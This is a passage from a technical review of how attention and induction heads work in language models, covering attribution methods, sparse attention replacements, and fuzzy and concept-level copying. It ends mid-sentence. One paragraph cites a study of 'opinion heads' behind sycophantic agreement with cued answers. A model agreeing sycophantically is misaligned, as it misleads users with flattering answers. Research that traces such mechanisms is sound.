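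The signal descriptions deserve some caution. One language model wrote them, and another judged whether each description fitted the texts where its signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. ACC++ also doesn't trace signals back through MLPs. If an MLP turned "preceded by Aunt" into "name of an aunt", the method could identify the MLP as the source of the signal but not what caused the MLP to write it. Franco and colleagues have not published a circuit for a plain copying prompt like Sally, so a direct comparison with Kamath and colleagues isn't yet possible.

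### Testing for a match across many prompts

A third approach begins with a guess about what a head matches. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect many pairs of queries $q$ and keys $k$. In some pairs a chosen property matches, and in others it doesn't, while everything else stays the same as far as possible. They then compute

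$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

Interactions unrelated to the property appear in both averages, so they cancel in $\Delta C$. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions in which queries and keys encode the property, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions it takes up.

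The first test used single attention heads trained on artificial data, where the right answer was known. The method found the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had room for all the properties it needed. When it did not, the head represented the properties in overlapping directions, and the method could no longer separate them cleanly.

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. One task lists nine objects, each in a labelled box, and asks which box holds one of them, such as the jam. This resembles induction, because attending to the right label requires a link between the label and its object. They tested for two such links that earlier research had proposed, the object's identity and its place in the list. Identity usually took up 9 or 10 dimensions and list order 2 or 3.

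The researchers tested whether the heads use these dimensions by swapping the corresponding parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. So these heads, like the ones in Haiku that attend to "Sue", combine at least two matches. The test covers 1,000 prompts, so it is better evidence of a general pattern than a single example is.

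The method can also split a score into a part from identity, a part from list order and an unexplained remainder. If the identity and order directions overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever set the researchers remove first. The published example has a visible remainder, much like the error terms in a QK attribution.

The main drawback is that researchers have to name the property in advance. For the Sally prompt, they could compare names that follow the same title with names that follow a different one, and would probably find the match on "Aunt". They would be less likely to think to test for the names of aunts and uncles as a group. A QK attribution can reveal a feature like that even if no one has guessed it. A contrast across many prompts could then show whether the head also uses the feature in other texts.

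## Sparse replacements for attention, tried on induction

A QK attribution explains why one of the model's own heads attended to a position. But one head can do several unrelated things, and several heads can perform one function together, so heads may not be the best units to explain. Another approach replaces the whole attention layer with many simpler parts, as a transcoder does for an MLP. Whether such a replacement can explain the copying of "Sally" depends on where its attention pattern comes from.

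### Replacements that reuse the model's pattern

The simplest option is a sparse autoencoder on the output of an attention layer. It breaks down the vector that the heads wrote at the second "Aunt" into features, one of which might promote "Sally". With the attention patterns frozen, researchers can divide that feature's activation among the heads and positions that contributed to it. In the toy example, nearly all of it would come from "Sally". An ordinary attribution graph shows the same copied content, and both methods miss the match on "Aunt" because they treat the attention patterns as fixed.

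Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report on such autoencoders in *Progress on Attention*, an update they ask readers to treat as preliminary. They found induction features and added them to attribution graphs. The graphs then showed the layer and position at which attention acted, whereas edges between transcoder features add up paths through every layer. This was less useful than the researchers had hoped, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from it.

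They prefer another design, the multi-token transcoder. An encoder first reads each position separately, so that a "Sally" feature can become active at "Sally". Each feature $f$ then moves to later positions according to its own pattern, which is a mixture of the original heads' patterns:

$$\tilde A^f_{ij} = c^f_0 \, \delta_{ij} + \sum_h c^f_h \, A^h_{ij}$$

The learned weights $c^f$ are the same for every text. The term $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, which lets a feature stay where it is. A decoder then writes the features at their destination.

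Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads. Several features often had almost identical weights, so they shared an attention pattern and differed only in what they copied. Unlike an autoencoder on the output, the transcoder shows where a feature was active before it moved as well as where it arrived.

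However, the patterns $A^h$ still come from the original model. Nothing in the transcoder represents the match, so if "Cousin" replaces the first "Aunt", the transcoder gets the correct weight of 0.1 only because the original model recomputes that weight.

### Learning where to attend

A replacement can explain the match only if it computes attention itself. Jermyn and colleagues first tried to train a layer of many simple heads to reproduce an attention layer's output. Some of the new heads seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy and the layer was hard to train.

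The researchers also tried to reproduce attention patterns directly. Their method pairs each query-side feature with only one key-side feature and adds up the interactions to get the attention scores. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the attention scores, however many features the researchers added. Most were easy to interpret, including one for induction on surnames. But the researchers struggled to match the original patterns closely with only a few features active at a time.

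*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* gets further with a method called Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. It replaces a layer's heads with thousands of smaller ones, which can be called units to avoid confusion with the originals. Each unit has its own value direction $w_v$ and output direction $w_o$, and it computes a single number at each position:

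$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \, w_v^\top x_j$$

The unit then adds $z_i w_o$ to the layer's output. At each position, only the units with the largest $z_i$ contribute. Lorsa computes the pattern $A$ with its own learned QK circuit rather than taking it from the original heads, so replacing "Aunt" with "Cousin" can change $A$.

The researchers trained Lorsa on every layer of two models:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
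|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate Lorsa QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

The training text came from a pool of 800 million tokens for each model, cut into passages of 256 tokens for Pythia and 1,024 for Llama. Training minimised the squared difference between Lorsa's output and that of the original attention layer.

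### An induction unit for "you"

One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". If a text contains "thank you" and later reaches "thank" again, this unit helps to predict "you". The researchers describe its parts in terms of features:

- The query responds to features for "current token is X", where X is one of several words that often come before "you", such as "thank", "with" or "do".
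- The key responds to features for "previous token is X" and for "current token is you".
- The value direction reads mainly from features for the current token being "you" or "your".
- The output activates a "say you" feature and raises the logits of various "you" tokens.

The researchers identified the query and key features by removing one feature at a time from the input and recomputing the attention pattern. Frozen-attention explanations leave out this recomputation, although the pattern recomputed here is that of the sparse replacement, not the original attention layer.

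The textbook circuit also matches X with "previous token is X". Here the key has an additional feature, "current token is you", so the unit attends to "you" partly because it is "you", much as the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku tend to attend to names in general. This could simply result from specialisation, because a unit that copies only "you" doesn't need to attend to other positions.

The unit also shows why the QK circuit needs more than one dimension. With one dimension, the attention score would be the product of one number from the query and one from the key. Opposite signs could separate "thank" from "with", but "do" would have to share a sign with one of them, and the unit would confuse those two. Separating all three words takes at least two dimensions, and more dimensions make a longer list easier to separate.

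In tests on Pythia, reconstruction became much worse when the QK circuits had fewer than the 64 dimensions of the original heads, and the researchers suggest that induction may be one reason. They therefore keep all 64 dimensions and save parameters by having 64 units share each circuit. Units that share a circuit often have related functions, but some groups have no obvious connection, so it isn't clear that each unit can be understood on its own.

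Other units perform induction for surnames, for abbreviations, for the word after "and" or "with", and for Italian text. To measure how understandable Lorsa is overall, the researchers had GPT-4o describe each unit from the eight passages where it was most active, then use the description to predict the unit's activity in other passages. They ran the same test on where each unit's input came from. For both tests, they compared samples of 100 units with samples of 100 autoencoder features in each of Pythia's 12 layers, making 24 comparisons. Lorsa did significantly better in 6, worse in 3, and about the same in 15.

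So Lorsa's units are about as easy to describe as autoencoder features, and unlike those features, they also provide an account of attention. The test does not show that this account is correct for the original model.

### Whether the learned pattern is the model's own

Lorsa is trained to reproduce an attention layer's output, without comparing its attention patterns to the layer's. A Lorsa unit could therefore learn to copy "Sally" because it is a name, even if the original model relies on the match with "Aunt".

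One experiment shows that Lorsa departs from the original QK circuits. When the researchers fixed its QK parameters to the original ones, Lorsa left 12.4% of the output variance unexplained. When it could learn its own, it left 11.3% unexplained from a random start and 11.2% when it started from the original parameters. They conclude that Lorsa learns information that the original QK parameters don't contain. This improves reconstruction slightly, but it also means that an explanation of Lorsa's attention may not explain the model's. It would be useful to check whether replacing "Aunt" with "Cousin" reduces support for "Sally" by the same amount in Lorsa and the original model.

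Induction also needs an earlier step that records, at "Sally", that the previous token was "Aunt". The researchers obtained an induction graph in a two-layer model but report that their early attempts to find Lorsa units connected through queries or keys failed. The "you" unit therefore accounts for the second half of an induction circuit, but the source of its "previous token is X" features still needs to be traced.

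A more practical problem is that most of the units never become active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to initialising the units randomly, even though attention outputs occupy relatively few directions. Initialising each group of units with one original head's QK parameters, and in the directions that head uses, sharply reduced the number of inactive units and improved reconstruction.

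### Attribution graphs with attention nodes

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team that works on Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models, which replace both the attention and the MLP layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in April, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, that Neuronpedia users can now generate circuit-tracing graphs with these models for Qwen3-1.7B. According to the labels in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the Lorsa sets have about 16,000 units each, with 64 active at a time.

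In an ordinary attribution graph, attention contributes to the edges but isn't shown separately. In a graph built with Lorsa, each active Lorsa unit is a node, and selecting it shows the query-side and key-side features that contributed most to its attention, singly and in pairs. For the Sally prompt, a good result would be a unit that promotes "Sally" and has "current token is Aunt" paired with "previous token is Aunt" near the top of its list. If the model relied mostly on a preference for names, a different pair should rank higher.

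The announcement illustrates the method with a graph that leads from Dallas to Austin. This example tests factual recall, where the model has to supply a word that isn't in the prompt, so it provides little evidence about induction. A graph of the Sally prompt would be a better test. It would still explain the replacement's attention, so researchers would need to check the result against Qwen3-1.7B itself.

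### Making the model's own attention sparser

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead of building a replacement. They continue training it with a gate between every pair of positions. The gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it opens is $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A closed gate sets the attention weight to zero after the softmax:

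$$o_i = \sum_j G_{ij} \, A_{ij} \, v_j, \qquad G_{ij} \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss near a chosen target. In GPT-2, 0.22% of the gates stayed open; the target loss was 3.50, and the original model's loss was 3.48. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 0.44% stayed open; the target loss was 2.29, and the original model's loss was 2.25.

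One test was a copying task in which the prompt gave a string of letters, then repeated it without its last letter, "S", which the model had to supply. Accounting for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. Those 9 heads showed clearer induction patterns, with each token attending to one position a fixed distance back.

These patterns don't show how the heads find the right position. When a whole string repeats, every letter is the same distance from its earlier copy, so matching by letter and matching by position produce the same pattern. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of heads in GPT-2 that match through position, so position matching is a real possibility here.

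Draye and colleagues also trained transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and built ten attribution graphs for each. They measured how much of an edge depends on a head, or on one query–key pair within it, by subtracting the paths that avoid that component. The sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. The time per graph fell from several hours to several minutes.

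This makes it easier to find the attention scores that need explaining. In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carry 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. With so few heads, the researchers could trace what influenced the queries and keys. The keys depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large". The graph's edges would not have shown this, because they still treat the attention patterns as constants.

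Competition between positions also remains. Because the gate acts after the softmax, a position behind a closed gate can still reduce the weight on an open one. Suppose that $q_i^\top k_j$ is 8 at "Sally" and −8 at nine other positions. The gate at "Sally" is almost certain to open, and the others are almost certain to stay closed. With 64-dimensional keys, the softmax divides these numbers by 8, so the scores are 1 and −1 and "Sally" gets a weight of

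$$\frac{e}{e + 9e^{-1}} \approx 0.45$$

The nine closed positions take up the other 0.55 but contribute no content. With the patterns frozen, they also receive no attribution, even though lowering their scores further would increase copying of "Sally".

A more basic limitation is that post-training changes the model and may give it a simpler way to copy. The nine heads explain how the sparse GPT-2 copies the letter, but the original model's 61 heads may have done it differently.

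### One behaviour or many units

Autoencoders on attention output, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa each give a unit a single output direction, so a head that can copy many different words becomes many units. Luger, Kamath and colleagues object that this copying might be better understood as a single behaviour. They add that the QK circuits remain high-rank, so splitting up the output doesn't make the match any easier to read.

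The objection is strong for literal copying. An induction head can repeat random tokens that never appeared together in training, and the "you" unit captures only a small part of that ability. Lorsa can't have a separate unit for each token, because Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and a layer has only about 6,000 units. The groups of induction features with nearly identical patterns in multi-token transcoders also look like pieces of a larger whole. The splitting does less harm when explaining a single prompt, since explaining "Sally" requires only the units active on that prompt.

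In their early replacement layer, Jermyn and colleagues tried to let the units vary in size. They penalised each head by

$$\big( \lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_* \big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the head's combined QK and OV matrices and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If every nonzero singular value is 1, this sum is the rank.

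With $\beta = 0.75$, an induction head with rank 10 in both circuits has a penalty of $100^{0.75} \approx 31.6$. Splitting it into ten heads with one output direction each means repeating the match ten times, which raises the penalty to $10 \times 10^{0.75} \approx 56.2$. Two unrelated skip-trigrams, by contrast, have a penalty of $4^{0.75} \approx 2.8$ in one head and 2 in separate heads. The penalty therefore favours keeping induction together and separating unrelated behaviours, but it was hard to get the layer to train well.

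Their later results suggest that there may be no single correct size. When they grouped transcoder features by attention pattern, the cluster sizes varied smoothly. If induction were one large behaviour and skip-trigrams were many small ones, the grouping should have produced a few large clusters and many small ones.

The main argument for fine units is that a behaviour may be spread over several heads, so no single head explains it. When Jermyn and colleagues limited each transcoder feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. They also trained a single autoencoder on two layers containing the clearest induction heads. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, which suggests that some behaviours are also spread across layers. Lorsa would not capture this,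 because it replaces one layer at a time.

The Lorsa units support the same conclusion, although the paper's figures differ. The main text reports that about 25% of units are spread over several heads. An appendix reports that about half the units need more than one original head to supply 90% of their output, and a quarter need at least three. The appendix is more informative because it explains how the researchers counted.

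The "you" unit is one of these, since it draws almost equally on two heads in Pythia's sixth layer. However, each head also performs induction by itself. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread over heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to understand in any one head but clear when several are viewed together. The "you" unit doesn't meet that standard, because its two heads could be redundant copies.

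## Fuzzy induction: matching by meaning, sound or role

Text often repeats a pattern without repeating its words. For example, a French translation may follow an English sentence, or a poem may return to a rhyme. A literal induction head can't use these patterns, because the current token has no earlier copy. But some heads in large models can, and researchers call this behavior fuzzy induction.

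Olsson and colleagues proposed the idea in 2022. They write literal induction as

$$[A][B] \dots [A] \to [B]$$

and the looser version as

$$[A^*][B^*] \dots [A] \to [B]$$

where $A^*$ resembles $A$ and $B^*$ resembles $B$. If $A^*$ and $A$ differ, the match is loose, and the QK circuit has to recognise the resemblance. If $B^*$ and $B$ differ, the copy is loose, and the OV circuit or a later layer has to turn one into the other. A graph with frozen attention should therefore be able to show a loose copy but not a loose match.

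### Exact matches and near matches

A head can match both exactly and loosely. Suppose that a head adds 4 to the attention score at a position if the token before it names the same kind of relative as the current token, and another 2 if the two tokens are identical. Among ten positions, a text mentions Uncle Robert and Aunt Sally, and it ends in "Aunt". The score is then 6 at "Sally", 4 at "Robert" and 0 at the other eight positions, so the weight on "Sally" is

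$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + e^4 + 8} \approx 0.87$$

and "Robert" gets about 0.12. If the text never mentioned Aunt Sally, "Robert" would get 0.86. The head copies literally when it can and otherwise uses the closest match, much like what Olsson and colleagues call an "in-context nearest neighbor" algorithm.

The heads that copy "Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a little fuzzy, since Kamath and colleagues found that they match on the names of aunts and uncles as a group. Luger and colleagues also report fuzzy heads that match "aunt" with "uncle". They found other heads that match words across languages, words with their opposites, or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

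### Translation and pattern matching

Olsson and colleagues searched their 13-billion-parameter model for heads that copy random sequences but also do something more abstract. One such head helps translate between English, French and German. As the model works through a translation, the head attends to the word in an earlier version of the sentence whose meaning should come next. Languages differ in word order and in how many tokens a word takes, so the head's attention jumps around instead of moving steadily forward.

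Here both the match and the copy are approximate. The head sometimes attends to the right foreign word without directly raising the logit of its translation, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the head's output further. The head's low copying score on random tokens fits this guess: it scores 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the model's literal copying head.

Another head matches lines of made-up text by the kinds of words they contain. Each line has two words and a number that depends on their categories, so a month with an animal always gets the same number. After "January bird", the head attends mainly to the line with "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word but starts with a color. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. The model can copy the number literally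 even though the words differ. The head has a copying score of 0.69.

Both examples come from a single model, and Olsson and colleagues call them anecdotal. The researchers could not trace the matches, but they suggested that these heads use the same mechanism as literal induction heads and apply it to more abstract features. Testing this requires a way to see which features the query and key contain.

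### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku using HeadVis, their tool for exploring attention heads. In one text, the head performs some ordinary induction, such as attending from the end of "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". But its strongest attention is from "gleam", a word that has not occurred before, to the line break after "dream".

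The researchers computed QK attributions for these two positions and similarly split the head's output into pairs of value and output features. The table compares the most important features with those expected for literal induction on "Aunt Sally".

| Part of the head | Literal induction | Rhyme head |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The current token is "Aunt" | An "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key | The token after "Aunt" | A line break after an "ee" sound |
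| Value | The current token is "Sally" | The current token is a line break |
| Output | Say "Sally" | Say a line break |

The value and output features follow the usual pattern for literal copying. Only the query and key features differ, because they match a sound instead of a token. Luger and colleagues conclude that the fuzziness "lives entirely in QK". This supports Olsson and colleagues' suggestion, at least for this head, because the circuit has the same form as one for literal copying.

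The evidence consists of attributions for one pair of positions, without an intervention on the head. The example also doesn't fully separate sound from spelling, because "dream" and "gleam" share their last three letters. It would help to replace "dream" with "scheme", which rhymes with "gleam" but has no "ea", and then with "bread", which has the "ea" but a different vowel sound. If the head matches sounds, it should still attend to the line break after "scheme" but much less to the one after "bread".

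### What the induction score misses

Luger and colleagues use an induction score to find induction heads. For a head $h$, it is the average attention weight over all pairs of positions that fit the literal pattern:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} A^h_{ij}$$

The set $P$ contains the pairs of positions $i$ and $j$ where the token just before $j$ matches the token at $i$. Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score measures the same thing on repeated random tokens, while Luger and colleagues use ordinary text.

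The attention from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" doesn't count towards this score, because "dream" and "gleam" are different tokens. The score counts only a fuzzy head's literal matches. Luger and colleagues find the score useful for locating induction heads, but point out that it does not track fuzzy induction.

A high score doesn't show that a head is literal either. On random tokens, the translation head scores 0.85 and the pattern-matching head 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the literal copying head. This makes sense if the heads match on properties of tokens, because a token shares all its properties with an exact copy of itself. But a head that depends on a line ending or a particular role in a sentence could score low, because random text may contain nothing for it to match.

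The score also measures only where a head attends, not what it copies. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses measures of induction to find the training examples that promote induction. A measure based on attention alone worked worse than one covering the whole head, including its value and output matrices.

Researchers still rely on literal scores. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) studies models with a separate component for copying and counts every head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head. On sequences of 128 tokens, its models had 4 such heads, while ordinary models had 13–15. This is good evidence that the separate component takes over literal copying, but the count could miss heads that match loosely.

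The limitation matters more in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which identifies "opinion heads" that respond to a cue naming a particular answer. To check that these are not induction heads, the researchers measured prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. Seven heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored above the 95th percentile on both measures, but none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them, so literal induction is an unlikely explanation. However, a head that matches on something absent from random text could fail both tests, because it would attend to the wrong positions and have little to copy there.

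Depth is at best a rough guide to how loosely an induction head matches. Luger and colleagues find that early induction heads in Haiku often copy literally and that mid-layer ones are fuzzier. This seems natural, because a model needs some layers to work out what a word means or how it sounds. But the translation head that Olsson and colleagues describe is in layer 7 of 40, well before the literal copying head in layer 21. (They place the pattern-matching head in layer 8 in one part of the paper and layer 26 in another.)

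### Copying words instead of tokens

The translation head raises the question of what a head carries when it doesn't copy a token exactly. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models copy in two parallel ways. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word.

Their test for concept heads uses words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing":

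1. They write a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeat the random tokens and add "w".
2. In a second version, they replace everything before the repeat with other random tokens, so that the model has nothing to copy.
3. They run the model on the second version, but give one head the output it had in the first version at the last random token, just before "w".
4. They measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

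A head that copied only the next token would make "w" more likely. If a head also makes "ax" more likely, it has probably carried information about the whole word. The head's concept copying score is the average of this increase over 1,024 names and other terms. To find token heads, the researchers instead copied random tokens and measured each head's effect on the first token.

Concept heads might simply copy several tokens at once, whether or not the tokens form a word. Feucht and colleagues checked this by measuring the heads' effect on the second token of a random series. Some heads did promote it, but the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words.

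Single heads have very small effects, though. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the next head. The score can rank heads, but removing many of them together gives stronger evidence.

For this, the researchers gave the model a numbered list of ten words followed by a second list that it had to complete. The second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of the first. They removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated text, and they tested each task on 1,024 prompts. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

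| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either intervention because it has two ways to copy them. The gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest with about 80 heads removed.

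The researchers also asked the models to copy whole sentences. Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase. In one sentence, it changed "in many cases" to "many times" and moved several phrases around. Llama-3-8b turned a four-line Python loop into a single line with the same effect. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people may read the word "canary" aloud as "parrot". The comparison fits these examples, but the other models' versions of the code were not equivalent to the original.

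The two routes are less separate in some models than in others. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also made the model less accurate at copying nonsense. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also hurt performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, so its two routes may not have fully separated. Even in Llama-2-7b, the separation was weaker for single-token words.

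*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) offers some support from a different task, in which models must reuse the right pronoun for a person. It identified heads for both kinds of copying and found that removing the concept-level heads caused large, consistent drops in accuracy.

### How concept heads find the right word

These experiments provide more evidence about how heads copy than about how they match. Both lists in the task are numbered, so a head that has to supply item 10 could match "10" with "10", as a literal induction head would. In that case, the match would be exact and only the copy would be loose. In the test with "waxwing", the tokens before the word also repeat exactly.

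Concept heads still can't use quite the same match as textbook induction heads. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane". Across the model's heads, those with higher concept copying scores tend to attend more to the last token of a word (r = 0.44), and those with higher token copying scores tend to attend more to the next token (r = 0.63).

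The last token is a sensible place to find the meaning of the whole word, but a previous-token head there would not supply the key that the concept head needs. At "ane", it would record "p", while the key must contain information about what came before "windowpane". Some other component must supply that information, perhaps by carrying it across the whole word. Feucht and colleagues measure where the heads attend but do not trace how the keys arise, so how the heads find those positions remains largely unexplained.

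Feucht and colleagues tested what concept heads carry. In an example on their project's website, a model was translating "niño" ("child") from Spanish to Italian. They transferred the output of its concept heads to a prompt in which the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote "child" in Chinese, so the heads had apparently carried the meaning without the language. In Llama-2-7b, this worked best with about 80 heads.

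A different set of heads seems to carry information about the output language. Feucht and colleagues call them function vector heads, because their outputs represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Transferring these outputs from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one made the model give the same word in English instead of Russian. The division between the two sets of heads isn't perfect. Transferring outputs from a Spanish–Italian prompt to a Japanese–Chinese one did not change the output language, and in both Llama models the top concept head is also the top function vector head.

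### Heads that promote a related word

Some heads promote a word other than the one they attend to, even when no translation is involved. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied such heads in InternLM2-1.8B. If a text mentions a nice pen for writing, such a head might attend to "pen" and promote "nice" or "writing".

The researchers used scientific abstracts with labelled relations between terms. They selected cases in which a head attended to one word of a related pair at least 2.2 times as strongly as to any other token. They then worked out how much the head raised the probability of each token that had already appeared, relative to the average, and calculated the related word's share of the total increase:

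$$a = \frac{q_{\text{related}}}{\sum_k q_k}, \qquad q_k = \max(0, \, p_k - \bar p)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the head's output gives to token $k$, and $\bar p$ is its average over all earlier tokens. For subject-verb and verb-object links, the best heads reached about 0.3. When the researchers always used the tenth token as the "related" word, the value stayed below 0.1. They also tested seven semantic relations, such as "part of" and "used for", and found 5 to 15 heads for each.

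Ren and colleagues call these "semantic induction heads", but the name is a little misleading because their definition doesn't require the current token to match anything earlier. Their work shows that a head can copy loosely, attending to one word and promoting another, but it doesn't explain why the head attends to the word it does.

They also trained a 20-layer model and found that some heads began to encode these relations after about 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. Around the same time, the model learned to infer rules from labelled examples in its prompt. Ren and colleagues infer that the heads play a crucial role in this ability, but the evidence doesn't establish this because they did not remove the heads to see whether the ability disappeared.

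### What a frozen graph would show

A frozen graph should do best on heads of the kind Ren and colleagues describe. The most distinctive thing about such a head is that it attends to one word and promotes another, and an edge from "pen" to "nice" would show this. This prediction, like the ones that follow, is based on how frozen graphs are built, not on published graphs of these heads.

Translation should also produce an informative graph. If one set of heads carries the concept of a child and another carries the language, both are content, so the graph could show them combining to produce the Chinese word. It would not show the alignment, meaning why the model attended to the word for "child" in the original text rather than to its neighbour.

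Suppose the French list ends with "9. froid" and "10. mort" ("cold" and "death"), and the model has to supply item 10 of the English list. If we swap the two numbers but not the words, a head that matches numbers will attend to "froid". If its attention is frozen, it will still attend to "mort", and the model will still be inclined to write "death". A head that follows the order of the list would attend to "mort" whether or not attention is frozen, so the frozen graph would look the same for both kinds of head.

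A frozen-attention explanation would capture less of what the pattern-matching head does, because nearly all of it is finding the match. The graph would show a number copied from the line with "April fish", but not that the head attended to that line because its month and animal matched another month and animal. So it couldn't explain why the model hadn't copied the number after "grey bird".

For the rhyme head, the graph would show a line break copied from the end of an earlier line, but not the rhyme. The feature for the "-ea" sound at the end of a line might still appear, because any word that ends a line makes a line break likely. A reader could easily mistake that feature for evidence of the rhyme, but the edge would be the same if nothing rhymed with "gleam".

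Testing the rhyme through the model's output is harder than testing the match on "Aunt", because every line break has much the same content. Suppose that four of the ten positions in the toy example are line breaks, that the score is 6 at the one after "dream" and 0 elsewhere, and that the copy gain is 10. The four line breaks together get a weight of 0.985, so the head adds 9.85 to the logit of a line break. If we replace "dream" with "night", all the scores are 0, but the line breaks still get a weight of 0.4 and the head adds 4.0. The rhyme therefore accounts for about 5.9, compared with 8.8 for the match on "Aunt". Other computations in the model may also favor a line break, which would further reduce the rhyme's effect on the prediction.

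Measuring the head's attention directly would be better, since the weight on that line break falls from 0.978 to 0.1. Researchers could also suppress the "ee" sound feature only in the input to the head's keys, as Kamath and colleagues did with the names of aunts and uncles. Any fall in the head's output would then come from losing the rhyme.

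## Abstract induction: roles, rules and relations

The rhyme head matches words by sound, which doesn't depend on the prompt. A model can also match words by a property they have only in the current prompt, such as being the correct answer to a question or having a certain place in a repeated pattern. In these cases of abstract induction, the model sometimes copies a token and sometimes produces a word that isn't in the prompt.

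### Copying the correct answer

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The prompt ended in "Answer: (", and the model continued with "B". The original attribution graph has a direct edge from "B" features on the "B" token to the "B" logit or to "say B" features, but it doesn't show why the model attended to "B" instead of "A" or "C".

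Literal induction can't select one of the three letters. The prompt ends in an opening bracket, and the same bracket came before each letter, so a head that matched only on the preceding token would attend to all three equally.

Instead, the heads that carry the edge attend by role. Their QK attributions pair "correct answer" features in the key with both the query-side bias and a query feature that Luger and colleagues describe as being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The bias makes these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and the feature strengthens that tendency when the prompt calls for a correct answer.

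To test this, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features in the keys for option B, first alone, then while adding those features to option A, and then while adding them to option C. The model's answer moved with the features.

This explains why the model chose "B", but not how it marked 1945 as correct. In the graph, features for 1945 as the end of the war appear to combine with features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes hide the rest of the mechanism.

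If we exchange 1776 and 1945, the right answer becomes "A", but a frozen model would still copy "B".

### One head, many kinds of relevant content

Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads, which they call the answer-selection head, on ordinary text. None of the examples that activated it most contained a multiple-choice question. It also attended to content that mattered for classifying a text's sentiment and for a dialogue between two speakers.

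In every example studied, the OV circuit copied the content at the attended token, much as in literal induction. The QK circuit paired key features for content the model had marked as relevant with query features for being about to produce such content. But the features differed from text to text. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. So the head might perform one general behaviour, or several that only look alike.

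To find out, the researchers compared features after projecting them through the head's key weights:

$$\cos\big(W_K v_f, \; W_K v_g\big)$$

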